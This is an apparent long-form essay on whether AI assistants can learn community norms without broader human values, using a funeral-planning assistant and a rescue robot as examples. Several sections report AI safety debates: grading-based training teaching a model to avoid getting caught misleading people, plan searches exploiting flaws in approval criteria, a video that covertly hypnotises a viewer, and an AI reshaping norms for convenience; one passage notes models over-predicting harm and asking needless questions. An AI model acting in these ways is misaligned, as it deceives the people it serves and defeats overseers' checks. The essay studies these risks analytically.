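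A Bayesian model predicted these judgments, but so did a simple count of how many characters complied. The Bayesian model did better in a stricter test, but its advantage was uncertain because the 95% range for its effect included zero. The experiments show that people quickly suspect a norm when they see others acting alike, but not whether they are right to, because the characters followed a script and there was no real community to check against.

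### A simulated newcomer

In a computer simulation, researchers can check whether a learner gets the norms right because they know which norms are in force. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, simulated agents that gather apples beside a river that slowly becomes polluted. Three experienced agents follow five norms, two prohibitions and three obligations. One norm requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 time steps when more than 30% of it is dirty. A newcomer has to identify the five norms among 68 candidates by watching the experienced agents.

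The newcomer assumes that everyone else knows the norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests. When an agent walks past apples it could have eaten, the newcomer raises the probability of each candidate norm that would explain this. It adopts a norm once its probability reaches 0.95. Considering all combinations of 68 norms would take far too much computation, so the newcomer updates its belief in each norm separately.

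After 300 steps, the newcomer had adopted 83% of the real norms on average. Earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. Some of the false norms did little harm because they overlapped with real ones, such as a duty to clean the river at a slightly different level of dirt. Others came from coincidences. For example, the cleaners never let more than 55% of the river get dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when it was that dirty and concluded that moving was forbidden. An assistant could similarly conclude that dancing was forbidden at the funeral if nobody danced because the hall was too small.

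The newcomer also tended to miss a norm that was hard to follow. One obligation required farmers to pay the cleaners in apples, but the farmers had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm a probability of only 0.4. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that many human obligations are hard to fulfil, yet people still consider them binding.

Obligations were even more of a problem in another experiment, in which the researchers replaced each agent with a newcomer at the end of its life. A prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but no obligations survived even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to one role, so a newcomer had few others to learn from. The agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps and often abandoned a task halfway, which left even less for others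 to observe. This is discouraging for the granddaughter's request, since much of what she left unsaid concerns things the assistant should do.

The newcomer also had a large advantage over an assistant in an unfamiliar community, because the researchers had given it the list of 68 candidate norms. There are around 10.4 million ways to pick five norms from that list, so specifying one set takes about 23 bits. No such list exists for human customs, and a learner can't raise the probability of a norm it has never considered. An assistant that learns norms on demand therefore still needs broad knowledge of the kinds of norms that communities have, even if it doesn't know in advance which community has which.

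### Learning a group's altruism from its behaviour

An AI can also learn from people's behaviour without a list of rules. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which assigns a numerical value to features of a situation, from what people do. For example, if someone keeps giving things away, the AI would conclude that she values others having them. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method to learn how altruistic two groups of Americans were in a video game.

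The participants were 190 people who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Each had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. A second player, secretly a computer program, had to walk further to fetch onions. Participants could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this used time they could have spent on their own soup. In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24.

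The researchers then trained one AI on each group's behaviour. The AI trained on Latino participants placed a higher value on sharing, and this difference persisted in six new kitchen layouts without further training. It also donated more often in a different task, where an AI could keep its money or give some to a poorer agent. To make this possible, the researchers linked the two tasks by hand, in effect telling the AI that onions and money were both resources. They didn't test whether Latino and White people differ in the donation task, so the AI may have generalised in a way the groups themselves would not. Oliveira and colleagues mention that Maasai men in East Africa play a standard trust game differently when researchers describe it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

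Even this simple habit required a fair amount of data. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the AI learned from 2,958 occasions when a participant carried an onion somewhere, including 476 when they shared it. The data came from 300 one-minute rounds, or five hours of play. An assistant planning a funeral has to get dozens of customs right with only a short conversation to learn from. It might need far less data if its training had already taught it what such customs are usually like, but the researchers leave open how much data an AI would need to adapt to a new group.

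The study also shows that group membership is a weak predictor of how much one person will share. If sharing followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the differences between participants. Participants also shared more in the third round if the other player had helped them in the second. After the first round, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

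The AI learned how much the average member of a group seems to value helping, which is a modest form of value learning. This is not quite a norm, since nobody in the game objected to players who kept their onions, and the researchers did not ask participants what they considered appropriate. So anyone who prefers that AI learn norms because this avoids value learning would have to explain why an AI may not need the same methods to find out what a community expects.

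### Asking or acting

When the cues leave some doubt, the assistant can ask the granddaughter. Suppose the grandmother's community is equally likely to expect music at a reception or to forbid it, and each cue the assistant finds is four times as likely under the correct custom as under the other. Suppose also that acting on the wrong custom does 10 units of harm and asking does 1.

After one cue in favour of music, the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 0.8. Hiring a band would then have an expected loss of 0.2 × 10, or 2, which is more than the loss of 1 from asking, so the assistant should ask. After a second such cue, the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is about 0.94. The expected loss falls to about 0.6, so the assistant should hire the band. With these losses, it should act whenever the probability is above 0.9.

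If looking for the second cue adds no loss, the assistant should do so before asking. There is a 68% chance that the second cue will agree with the first and make a question unnecessary, and a 32% chance that it will contradict the first and bring the probability back to 0.5. The expected loss is about 0.7 for looking first, compared with 1 for asking immediately. For example, an assistant with access to the family's old invitations could check them before disturbing someone in mourning.

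The result depends heavily on how much harm a mistake is estimated to do. If a mistake did 20 units of harm, the assistant would need a probability above 0.95 to proceed without asking, so it should still ask after two cues. Current models may overestimate such harm. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested six language models on 450 scenarios in which someone breaks a norm. The models predicted negative sanctions when people expected observers to do nothing, and their answers matched human judgments less well when the observer was more socially distant from the offender. If a model overestimates the harm of offending a distant relative, it will ask questions that the granddaughter finds unnecessary or choose an overly cautious plan.

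Evidence also loses value as norms change. Suppose the community has a 1% chance each year of reversing its custom about music. Evidence that justified a probability of 0.94 twenty years ago then justifies only about 0.79 today, so an assistant relying on it should ask again. The granddaughter's knowledge may also be out of date if she moved abroad as a child and remembers only the funerals of that time. She can tell the assistant what she wants, but an aunt who still lives in the community may know better what the guests expect.

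Asking about each of forty customs separately would count as 40 units, more than a few mistakes would. It is better to ask a question that settles many customs at once, such as whether the family wants to follow the grandmother's tradition throughout the evening. Asking "Is there anything your relatives would find upsetting?" may also bring up customs the assistant has never heard of.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant knows there are two possible customs. If it has never heard of a community that forbids music at funerals, it may assign a probability of 0.99 to music being acceptable and hire the band without asking. Asking therefore works well only if the assistant recognizes that it may not know the custom. To know when to ask, it needs some idea of which customs vary between communities, which is much less to learn than what every community does.

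### Obeying every prohibition at once

An assistant that can't identify the community might, to be safe, avoid anything that any community forbids. It would still have to learn every community's prohibitions, and if communities forbid different things, it would have few acts left to choose from. Suppose each of 90 norm systems forbids 5% of all possible acts, independently of the others. Only 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%, of acts would then be allowed under every system.

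Real prohibitions overlap a great deal, so obeying all 90 systems would leave far more than 1% of acts. For example, *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* uses four everyday acts that people in many cultures consider inappropriate, including singing in a library and sleeping in a restaurant. If all 90 systems forbade the same 5% of acts, obeying all of them would still leave 95%.

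The 90 systems presumably share some prohibitions but not all. Suppose four fifths of each system's prohibitions are common to all 90, and the rest are independent. The common prohibitions then rule out 4% of acts, and each system forbids another 1%. That leaves about 37% of acts that every system permits. So even if most prohibitions are shared, the rest can rule out more than half of what an assistant might do. The loss would be smaller if neighbouring communities also shared many of their local prohibitions.

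However, the assistant needs only one acceptable option for each decision. If it has ten options for the music and each independently has a 37% chance of being acceptable everywhere, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will be. If each has only a 1% chance, that falls to about 10%. But the remaining option is likely to be bland, such as no music at all, and the fallback doesn't account for norms that require an act. A community that expects its mourners to sing would find silence as offensive as another would find a band, and the assistant couldn't learn from a list of prohibitions that it should provide a singer.

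Combining prohibitions works much better once the assistant has narrowed down which communities are involved. If the funeral involves two traditions and each independently forbids 5% of acts, about 90% of acts remain. The assistant could leave out the meat one side avoids and the alcohol the other avoids, and still plan a good meal. It would then need to ask only about customs that conflict, such as whether to sing.

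### What developers tell their models

The rules that developers publish for their models combine a few fixed limits with much room for adaptation. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to avoid flattening the world's diversity. Businesses and users can change many of Claude's default behaviours, but not a short list of hard constraints, which include never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These constraints restrict only what Claude itself does, so it can always obey all of them at once by declining a request, but declining can't satisfy a local norm that requires action.

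OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar structure. In its late 2025 editions, businesses and users cannot override certain top-level rules, but many other rules are defaults that they can change. When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI also wants the model to consider how bad a wrong assumption would be before deciding whether to ask for clarification.

Neither company tries to list the customs of particular communities, so its models must learn them in training or work them out from the conversation. The fixed limits would rule out almost nothing anyone might want at the grandmother's funeral, so the food, seating and music would still depend on what the assistant has learned about the two families and what it asks.

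## Whether knowing the norms or wanting to follow them is the hard part

An assistant that knows both families' customs could still ignore them, as people often ignore norms they know. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that a high-functioning psychopath can understand and imitate the norms of the culture he grew up in, but doesn't want to follow them. Byrnes gives a milder example from his own childhood. His parents told him that downloading music illegally was theft, so he did it without telling them.

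Here, an AI "wants" to follow a norm if it is more likely to choose a plan because the plan fits the norm, even when nobody is checking. Steering cost is the effort needed to make an AI want this. AI safety researchers have long distinguished knowing from wanting. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued years ago that an AI clever enough to be dangerous might know how to make itself safe but not want to.

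If steering is the hard part, and takes the same effort for one community as for thousands, the total number of distinct norms across communities matters much less than the reply implies.

### One motivation or five hundred rules

Byrnes argued that steering takes a constant amount of effort in a discussion with Stuart Armstrong, who thinks that safe action requires most human preferences. Byrnes suspected that Armstrong was imagining a very long list of everything a person cares about, with each item taking one unit of effort to instil, though Byrnes said he was probably misreading Armstrong. By that count, the 18,000 purely local rules in the earlier example with 90 societies would take 18,000 units.

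Byrnes thinks an AI that watches enough YouTube videos will form a decent concept of what people widely regard as uncontroversial and in keeping with prevailing norms. Its designers then make it want to stay within that concept. On this view, if the norms are more complex, the AI has to watch more videos, but changing its motivation is no harder.

Suppose there are K norms, each of which takes a units of effort to learn. If each norm must also be instilled separately, at b units each, the total effort is (a + b)K. If a single change of motivation that takes B units is enough for all of them, the total is aK + B. When B is 1,000 and K is 18,000, that change takes about 0.06 units of effort per norm, and less as the number of norms grows. But the formula puts no limit on B, so this fixed effort could still be enormous.

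In another discussion, Byrnes compared an AI that wants to follow London's cultural norms, whatever those are, with one that wants to follow 500 particular rules, such as speaking English, avoiding public nudity and not licking strangers. The rules may match the AI's understanding of London's norms, and the two AIs might behave identically at first. Their behavior diverges when the list is wrong or London's norms change. The first AI then has a reason to find out what Londoners expect, because it was mistaken about the facts, while the second has no such reason because those rules are what it wants to follow.

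An AI that serves everyone would need a broader motivation than the London one, such as wanting to follow the norms of whichever community a request concerns. This is still a single motivation, but the AI would have to work out whose norms apply. When Byrnes was a teenager, his parents' generation thought clothes should fit, while his friends at school thought they should be much too large. An AI buying him trousers could not have chosen a size just by wanting to follow the prevailing norms.

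Byrnes thinks a future AI with general abilities could learn a culture's norms fairly easily if it were motivated to. People can learn Bedouin culture by growing up in it, by moving to a Bedouin community as adults or, less completely, by reading and watching videos. But current models are poor at predicting how countries differ, which suggests that learning norms may be harder than Byrnes thinks, at least where few people have written their customs down.

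### How one change could cover every norm

*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) describes a way to make such a change in a hypothetical future AI that learns roughly as a brain does. One part of the AI models the world and produces thoughts, including plans. Another part assigns each thought a positive or negative value, roughly a weighted average of the values of the concepts in that thought.

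Byrnes illustrates the idea with a person whose greatest hero says that the moon is wonderful. If the remark makes a deep enough impression, the person will find moon posters, moon trading cards and trips to the moon attractive, although the hero mentioned none of them. The person will also dislike the thought of a villain blowing up the moon. Designers could do something similar to an AI by finding the activity in its network that corresponds to a concept and raising the value attached to it.

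Byrnes's example is the concept of human flourishing, but the method would work the same way for norms. Suppose the granddaughter's assistant is considering a cheap caterer who serves beer. It values saving money at +2 and offending local custom at −10, and averages the two, so the plan scores −4 and the assistant rejects it. Once designers set the −10, it lowers the score of every plan the assistant recognises as offensive, in any community. But if the assistant doesn't know that beer offends these mourners, the concept of offence isn't part of its thought about the plan, and the −10 has no effect. So the AI still has to learn the norms separately, even if its designers can instil the motivation all at once.

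The method could go wrong in several ways. Activity that seems to represent human flourishing might instead represent someone saying the words "human flourishing" in a video, so designers would have to study when it occurs and what it connects to. They would also have to make the change after the AI had understood the concept but before it was able and willing to undermine their plans. An AI that comes to value useful means, such as keeping a to-do list, might later pursue them at the expense of the goal they once served. Byrnes did not know whether the plan would lead to a good future, and he has since grown more pessimistic about it. None of these difficulties obviously grows with the number of norms, which supports his claim that the amount of work is constant but doesn't suggest that it is small.

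### Whether such a motivation already solves value learning

Byrnes gave the London example in response to an objection from the post's author, who was writing about how people might teach values to machines. The author argued that the whole problem is creating an agent whose internal objective points to Bedouin culture. If an AI is motivated to follow Bedouin norms, someone has already solved that problem, regardless of how the AI learns the details.

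Byrnes replied that by value learning he normally meant watching people and working out their actual preferences. In his view, designers who had built the first of his two London AIs would not have done value learning, but they would have made great progress towards a safe AI and could hope that it would do the value learning by itself. He added that he wasn't sure his definitions were standard.

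Much of this disagreement is about what "value learning" means. If it includes making the AI care about what people value, the author is right that most of the work is done once an AI has learned values. If it means only finding out what people value, Byrnes is right that the work has hardly begun at that point. Both think motivation is the hard part, but they leave open how much an AI must know before anyone can give it that motivation. It would at least need to distinguish what Londoners expect of one another from what they merely tend to do, such as complain about the trains. That takes some knowledge of norms in general, but far less than a full list of London's norms.

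Armstrong also treats motivation as central. Rohin Shah had suggested that a well-motivated AI could ask people what they prefer, so nobody would have to work out in advance how human values extend to every situation. Armstrong answered that a duty to ask would only slow down a malevolent AI. He added that an AI that cared only about receiving feedback might fill the universe with artificial humans who always supplied it. He concluded that to be well-motivated, an AI needs far more knowledge of human values than people usually assume.

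A participant in that discussion replied that a human, Alice, could help Bob if she wanted to, without knowing what he would prefer after ideal reflection. The participant thought she could probably help an alien too, if she was very cautious until she had learned how it thought. Armstrong doubted that she could ever understand a sufficiently alien mind. If he is right, an AI could want to follow our norms and still fail to learn them, because it would misread the evidence. This worry seems less serious for norms than for people's deeper preferences, since offended mourners will often say so.

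### Plans that pass the test and break the rules

An AI with the right concept of acceptable behaviour might still find plans that exploit errors in that concept. Byrnes wants an AI to act on a plan only if the plan bears less than a 1% resemblance to each item on a list, which includes causing destruction, doing something the AI's supervisor would dislike, and altering the AI's own motivation. If no plan passes, the AI does nothing, which is always allowed, and it can ask its supervisor to reconsider.

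Another commenter objected that a search for plans that satisfy handwritten criteria will find plans that violate criteria nobody wrote down. The criteria are useful only if the AI's ideas come from somewhere else. Byrnes's criteria rely on concepts the AI has learned, so they may cover more than a handwritten list would, but learned concepts also have errors that a search can find.

It matters where the plans come from. Suppose a standard approves every acceptable plan but also mistakenly approves one in 1,000 unacceptable ones.

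| Source of the AI's ideas | Unacceptable ideas before the check | Unacceptable plans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating experienced funeral planners | 5% | about 1 in 19,000 |
| Searching blindly through possible plans | 99.9% | about 1 in 2 |

The standard is equally accurate in both rows. The second result gets worse if the AI then picks the cheapest approved plan, because breaking an unstated norm often saves money. For example, nobody may have needed a rule against holding a reception at four in the morning, when the hall costs least. An AI that starts from what human planners do would be unlikely to propose that time.

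Armstrong raised the subtler problem that a plan can look entirely normal but work by abnormal means. An AI might make an ordinary-looking explanatory video whose colours hypnotise the one person it wants to persuade. Byrnes answered that Armstrong was assuming a particular training method, in which people grade the AI's behaviour and it ends up trying to get good grades. He agreed that such an AI would probably learn to appear helpful and norm-following instead of being so. He preferred another method and had only "a shred of hope" for grading, and only if researchers become much better at seeing what goes on inside an AI.

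In later work, Byrnes explains why grading tends to produce the wrong motivation. "Don't get caught being misleading" is no more complicated than "don't be misleading", since both require the AI to keep track of what another person believes. An AI would probably learn to avoid getting caught sooner, because people get annoyed when they notice that it has misled them. Ending training early would not help if the bad motivation came first. Grading funeral plans might likewise teach an assistant to avoid offending people who complain.

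This also weakens the claim that steering takes a constant amount of effort. A grader can punish a breach only if they recognise it, so a developer who relied on grading might need graders from every community. The effort would then grow with the combined set of norms, unless an AI trained by graders from some communities came to respect the customs of the others.

### Measuring the gap in current models

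Byrnes thinks today's language models are basically fine as people now use them, mainly because they learn by imitating what humans write. He worries that later systems will learn more from rewards and less from imitation. Knowing a norm and wanting to follow it are hard to tell apart in a model that learns by imitation. A model that has read a great deal by Turkish hosts may behave like one without any separate step to make it want to. It neither knows nor follows a custom missing from its training text.

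*CultureForest*'results across three question forms suggest that models do not always act on norms they can recognise. The leading models usually picked the best of four responses but did much worse when they had to write their own. This gap could arise because a model does not recall the norm while writing, or because it recalls the norm but gives it too little weight, and only the second is a steering problem.

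Researchers could separate knowing the norms from wanting to follow them by stating the relevant norms in the prompt. If a model that had been breaking the norms then followed them, it had probably just failed to recall them before. A harder test would give the model a reason to break a norm it had just stated, such as a tight budget and a cheap caterer who serves meat the norm forbids.

A similar experiment could test whether the training needed to make a model follow norms it already knows stays constant as societies are added. Suppose that in each of 90 societies, a model follows 60% of the norms it can state correctly. Researchers then train it to follow the norms of ten of those societies, and its rate for those ten rises to 90%. If the rate also rises to 90% in the other 80, one round of training has given the model a general motivation to follow local norms. If it stays at 60% there,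 each society needs its own training, and the total amount of training grows with the combined set of norms.

Researchers could run this experiment twice, telling one copy of the model only to respect local customs and giving the other a list of the ten societies' rules. The comparison would show whether a general principle carries over to new societies better than specific rules do. Developers already use both kinds of instruction. Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms, which resembles Byrnes's first London AI, and also gives it a list of hard constraints, which resembles the second.

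### The same shortcut for human values

If one change can make an AI want to follow prevailing norms, one change might also make it want what humans value. *Plan for mediocre alignment* proposes this for human flourishing. An AI that has read enough human language must already have some concept of flourishing, so its designers would only have to make it value that concept more. If so, the difficulty of steering doesn't favour either target, because it doesn't depend on how many details the union of local norms contains or how deep or subtle human values are.

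Byrnes himself thinks it would take a lot more effort to instil a particular person's preferences, with all their quirks and edge cases, than to instil prevailing norms. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the effort is constant, because "whatever Alice wants" is as short a description as "whatever London expects". Perhaps the difference is that an AI can form its concept of prevailing norms by watching thousands of people, but can learn Alice's preferences only from Alice. If so, the effort depends on how clear a concept the AI already has, and the number of details matters only indirectly.

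*Plan for mediocre alignment* also says that a suitable concept should be a single idea rather than a chain of reasoning, and should match situations people can recognise in the real world. Coherent extrapolated volition, the best-known version of reflective values, does badly on the second requirement, since Byrnes says he has "no clue" what it would look like in practice.

Designers must also be able to find the concept inside the AI. Byrnes thinks this would be difficult for "I am being corrigible and helpful", because designers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful and could not tell sincerity from pretence. The concept of flourishing is easier to find, since the AI can encounter it by watching people.

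Norm-following lies somewhere between human flourishing and helpfulness. Many videos show people following customs and scolding those who don't, so the AI has plenty of examples from which to learn the concept. But designers want the AI itself to follow norms sincerely, which raises the same problem as helpfulness, so human flourishing may even be the easier target in this respect.

The symmetry therefore depends on what "shared human values" means. A core of things that nearly every community condemns, or a principle such as care, corresponds to a fairly ordinary concept, but reflective values do not. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* similarly argues that AIs already close to aligned would want to help us and should converge on human values, but that they need at least a definition of "human values" to do so.

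### What a community can check

Norms still have one advantage over reflective values, because members of a community can check a claim about their norms today. Suppose an AI is wrong about 10% of a community's norms. If members check 30 of its claims, chosen at random, they have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of finding no mistake. If it is wrong about only 1%, they need to check about 300 claims to be similarly confident of finding one. A community with few norms needs somewhat fewer checks, because each check covers a larger share of the list, but a community with 20,000 norms needs hardly more than one with 2,000.

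Nobody can check a claim about reflective values in this way, because nobody has finished reflecting. People can say whether they agree with a conclusion now, but they may be wrong about what they would think after more reflection, and that may depend on how they reflect. For example, someone might want to make himself completely certain that God exists before thinking any further. He can't do that today, and he may eventually realise that it would be a mistake. A technology that let him do it would have changed the outcome. One commenter on Byrnes's later work put the probability that most people would end up with similar moral judgments after long reflection at 0.7, but there is no obvious way to test that estimate.

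Shared values in the other two senses are easier to check. Researchers have already done some of this checking through ethnographies and surveys of what people in many societies approve of. The advantage therefore counts against reflective values in particular, not against everything people call human values.

Checking an AI also reveals more about what it knows than about what it wants. An assistant could answer all 30 questions correctly and still ignore the answers when planning the funeral. Members could watch what it does, but an AI that had only learned to avoid complaints would behave well while they watched.

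Wanting to follow a community's norms, whatever they are, also gives an AI no reason to leave those norms unchanged. For example, an AI might find it convenient to persuade mourners to accept cheaper food. Byrnes argues that an AI would not fool itself about something it values, just as someone who loves the moon would not make himself believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon. That argument does not cover changing the norms, which an AI could do without fooling itself. The community's norms against meddling might prevent this if the AI gave them enough weight.

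Tolerance for error, another advantage sometimes claimed for norms, comes from how an AI uses the norms or values it is given. *What is ambitious value learning?* warns that small errors in specifying what an AI should maximise can lead to bad results. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI built to follow instructions safely can tolerate much more error, because what matters most is its motivation to reject options for rogue behaviour. Byrnes similarly contrasts asking an assistant to help while avoiding anything catastrophic with asking it to turn someone's preferences into a formula and maximise it in every possible situation. Norms suit the more cautious approach because many of them limit behaviour. But designers could also use shared values as limits, by making an AI refuse whatever nearly every community would condemn, and gain much of the same tolerance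 for error.

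## Whether local norms can be applied to new cases without the values behind them

Suppose a delivery robot has learned not to enter a private home without an invitation. Through a window, it sees a man unconscious in a burning flat. Nobody can invite it in, so if it applies the norm as stated, it stays outside. A reader raised a similar case in response to Rohin Shah's proposal that AI systems learn to follow norms. Shah agreed that an AI that took written norms literally would face many such cases, and concluded that AI would have to infer norms from how people act and speak.

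Adding an exception for fires would not help much. The robot would also need exceptions for gas leaks, floods and small children alone on balconies. Those exceptions would need their own exceptions, for example when the burning flat is empty or firefighters have told everyone to keep back.

### Why norms run out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why no list can cover everything. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the agreement doesn't mention these exceptions. People leave such things out because they can't foresee every circumstance, writing them all down takes more effort than it is worth, and some are hard to describe or verify. They also leave some gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they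 know more or to let a court decide.

Norms have similar gaps, and they can also conflict. A community with 200 norms has 19,900 pairs of them. If only one pair in a hundred can conflict, there are about 200 possible conflicts, and which norm should take priority often depends on the details. For example, rescuing the man takes priority over his privacy in a serious fire, but not when the smoke comes from a toaster he is standing next to.

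New technology creates further gaps in local norms, such as whether the cousin may play a computer-generated speech in the grandmother's voice at the funeral. The robot is also a new case. Fire services generally tell passers-by to stay out of burning buildings because a would-be rescuer can easily become a second casualty. That reason hardly applies to a machine, so a robot that copied a sensible passer-by might let the man die. A commenter on a talk by the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan said that human rules are meant for beings with human habits and limitations. He thought these rules would fail in a society of octopuses, even if the octopuses had studied humans carefully.

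### The argument that norms require values

In 1981, the philosopher John McDowell gave a reason to think that an outsider cannot extend a community's norms without understanding what they are for. He was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that value judgments express attitudes instead of describing anything. On one version of that view, a word such as "disrespectful" combines a plain description of certain acts with a separable attitude of disapproval, so an outsider could learn which acts the word covers and ignore the attitude.

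McDowell doubted that people can always apply local norms to new cases without understanding the values behind them. At the grandmother's funeral, people might call it disrespectful to wear red, arrive early, refuse a second helping or praise the dead woman too briefly. These acts may have nothing in common except that they offend people who care about the dead in a particular way. An outsider who did not understand this concern could memorise every past example and still not know whether the computer-generated speech was disrespectful.

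Language models offer a partial test, because they rate many acts accurately although nobody has taught them the concerns behind the norms one by one. They may have learned those concerns from text, or they may rate acts accurately without them. They rate reading in church too harshly, which fits McDowell's argument because they seem to have missed the purpose of the reading. However, a person who had never been to church might make the same mistake.

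Stuart Armstrong argues that whatever a powerful AI does will have side effects, and that it must decide which of them matter. He imagines an AI that discovers its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, enough to shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Compared with the mass involved, killing every human would be a trivial change, so an AI that only tried to keep its physical impact small might kill everyone to restore the balance. To avoid this, it has to know which impacts people care about. Armstrong thinks even an AI making a cup of tea would need to learn almost all human preferences to judge which trade-offs are acceptable.

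One reader suggested that an AI might recognise morally neutral effects more easily than improvements. Armstrong replied that many neutral acts are neutral only on balance, so the AI must be able to weigh good effects against bad. The robot at the fire faces this problem because breaking down the door would damage the man's property and let in air that could feed the flames and endanger his neighbours.

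If McDowell or Armstrong is right, an AI that knows the user's local norms and tries to do what she wants must also learn what she and her community value, so intent alignment still requires value learning. But the reply from the union of norm systems would also be weaker. If a few concerns lie behind many norms, an AI that learned the concerns could predict norms nobody had told it about. The survey of 90 societies gives some reason to hope for this, since people in very different societies largely agreed on which everyday acts are vulgar or inconsiderate. However, McDowell's argument does not show that communities share their concerns. If each has its own, the AI must learn both values and norms for every community, although knowing a community's values would make its norms easier to learn.

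### Understanding a community without joining it

Someone can understand what a norm is for without caring about it. McDowell himself thought an outsider had only to try to make sense of the community's admiration for an act, not to share it. A historian can work out which insults would have led to a duel in 1800 while thinking that duelling was absurd. An AI could treat the mourners' concern for the dead as a fact about them. The AI's own motivation is a separate problem, which Byrnes in particular has stressed.

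This is a good reason to think an AI can apply a community's norms without first adopting its values. But the AI still has to infer what people value, so intent alignment does not avoid value learning. It may avoid ambitious value learning, since an assistant can understand a family's feelings about the dead without knowing enough to act well in every possible situation.

When a contract has a gap, people work out how their community would fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that an AI learn to do the same. The pea farmer doesn't need a theory of justice to know that a court would excuse him after a hurricane. They also argue that many human preferences come from working out how one's community would respond. The granddaughter may want a quiet reception mainly because she expects her aunts to disapprove of a loud one. An AI that recorded this as a basic preference would make mistakes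 whenever the guests changed.

Predicting people's judgments works well in the fire case. People have judged many rescues, and nearly everyone would forgive a robot for breaking a door to save someone and condemn one that stood outside. The computer-generated speech is harder because there are no past judgments of it. The assistant could look for similar cases, such as playing an old voicemail, which many families find comforting, or hiring an actor to imitate the grandmother, which many would find grotesque. To decide which case is closer, it would have to know why the first comforts people and the second disturbs them. So even a method meant to work for any community may require the AI to learn a good deal about what a particular community cares about.

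It is also unclear whose judgment the AI should predict, and whether it should predict their immediate or later judgment. The guests may gasp when they hear the voice and be grateful for it a month later. To predict their later judgment, the AI needs to know how their feelings would develop, which is a small step towards reflective values. A community's judgment can also be cruel. If the man in the burning flat were an outcast whom his neighbours would rather leave to die, a robot guided only by its predictions of their approval would leave him there. Developers would need to set some limits that don't depend on local opinion.

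### Norms as conventions

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes a way to apply norms without a separate step for values. It defines a convention as behaviour that people copy because of precedent, such as answering the telephone with "hello". A norm is a society-wide convention of approving or disapproving of some behaviour. To decide what to do, a person in effect answers three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. The theory models this as completing a pattern from memory, much as a language model continues a text.

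One argument for this account is that people often can't say what their norms are for. In experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, participants condemned acts such as eating one's own dog after it had died. They gave reasons, dropped them when reminded of details that ruled them out, and finally admitted they had none, but still condemned the acts. If a norm has no reason behind it, an AI has nothing to learn beyond the norm itself.

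These participants may still have had a concern that they couldn't put into words. McDowell would expect this, because on his view there may be no way to describe what the condemned acts have in common except in the community's own evaluative terms. The experiments show that people can make judgments they can't justify, but not whether they could make them without caring about anything.

Better evidence for the importance of convention comes from people who have the right values but still don't know what to do. In a story the theory borrows from the philosopher Peter Railton, a traveller named Martha is stranded overnight in Dallas and phones an old friend there. She can tell from her friend's voice that the invitation to stay is sincere. If she had been stranded in Tokyo, she would have hesitated to phone Kisho, a former exchange student she knew equally well. She would not have known whether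 calling without warning was polite, whether he would feel obliged to entertain her, or whether he would be insulted to learn that she had been in Tokyo and not called. Martha values friendship and wants to be considerate, but in Tokyo these values aren't enough for her to know what to do. An AI that perfectly understood shared human values would have the same problem in most of the world.

Guessing the purpose of a norm can also make things worse. Leibo and colleagues point to research showing that people depend on inherited practices without knowing why they work. They think it is generally hard to tell the rules that cooperation depends on from the silly ones, because people punish violations of both. Suppose mourners in the grandmother's community wash their hands in a basin when they leave the cemetery. An assistant that assumed the purpose was hygiene might replace the basin with hand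 gel and offend the mourners, which it could have avoided by copying the custom exactly.

Copying stops working in the case of the fire. A robot that asks what someone like itself does in a fire finds no precedent, because nobody is like it. If it compares itself to a passer-by, it should stay outside and call for help, and if it compares itself to a firefighter in protective clothing, it should go in. To choose between them, it has to know that passers-by stay outside because they could die. The theory allows for such cases. Under it, simulating other people's thoughts may be worth the effort when a situation is unfamiliar, complex and important enough, though people vary widely in how well they then act. So the disagreement with McDowell is partly about how common such cases are. The assistant could follow precedent for the seating, the food and the hymns, but it would have to think about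 the speech.

### How much an assistant has to know

Shah accepts that a safe AI must know something about human values, but he denies that it must know nearly all of them. He thinks an AI can act as a well-motivated personal assistant would. If it faces a choice that nobody anticipated, it tells the person her options, gives her true and useful information about their consequences, and lets her decide. If it can predict that her answer will depend on the order of its questions, it asks how she would like it to proceed. If there is no time to ask, it makes its best guess about what she would prefer. Shah thinks cases where an AI fails because it doesn't know some part of human values are mostly unlikely, solvable by deferring to people, or not very important.

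This works well for the computer-generated speech. The assistant can tell the granddaughter that some guests may find it moving and others horrifying, suggest she ask an aunt, and carry out her decision. It needs to know enough about people to realise the speech might upset someone, but it does not have to work out how a community with no settled view ought to feel about it.

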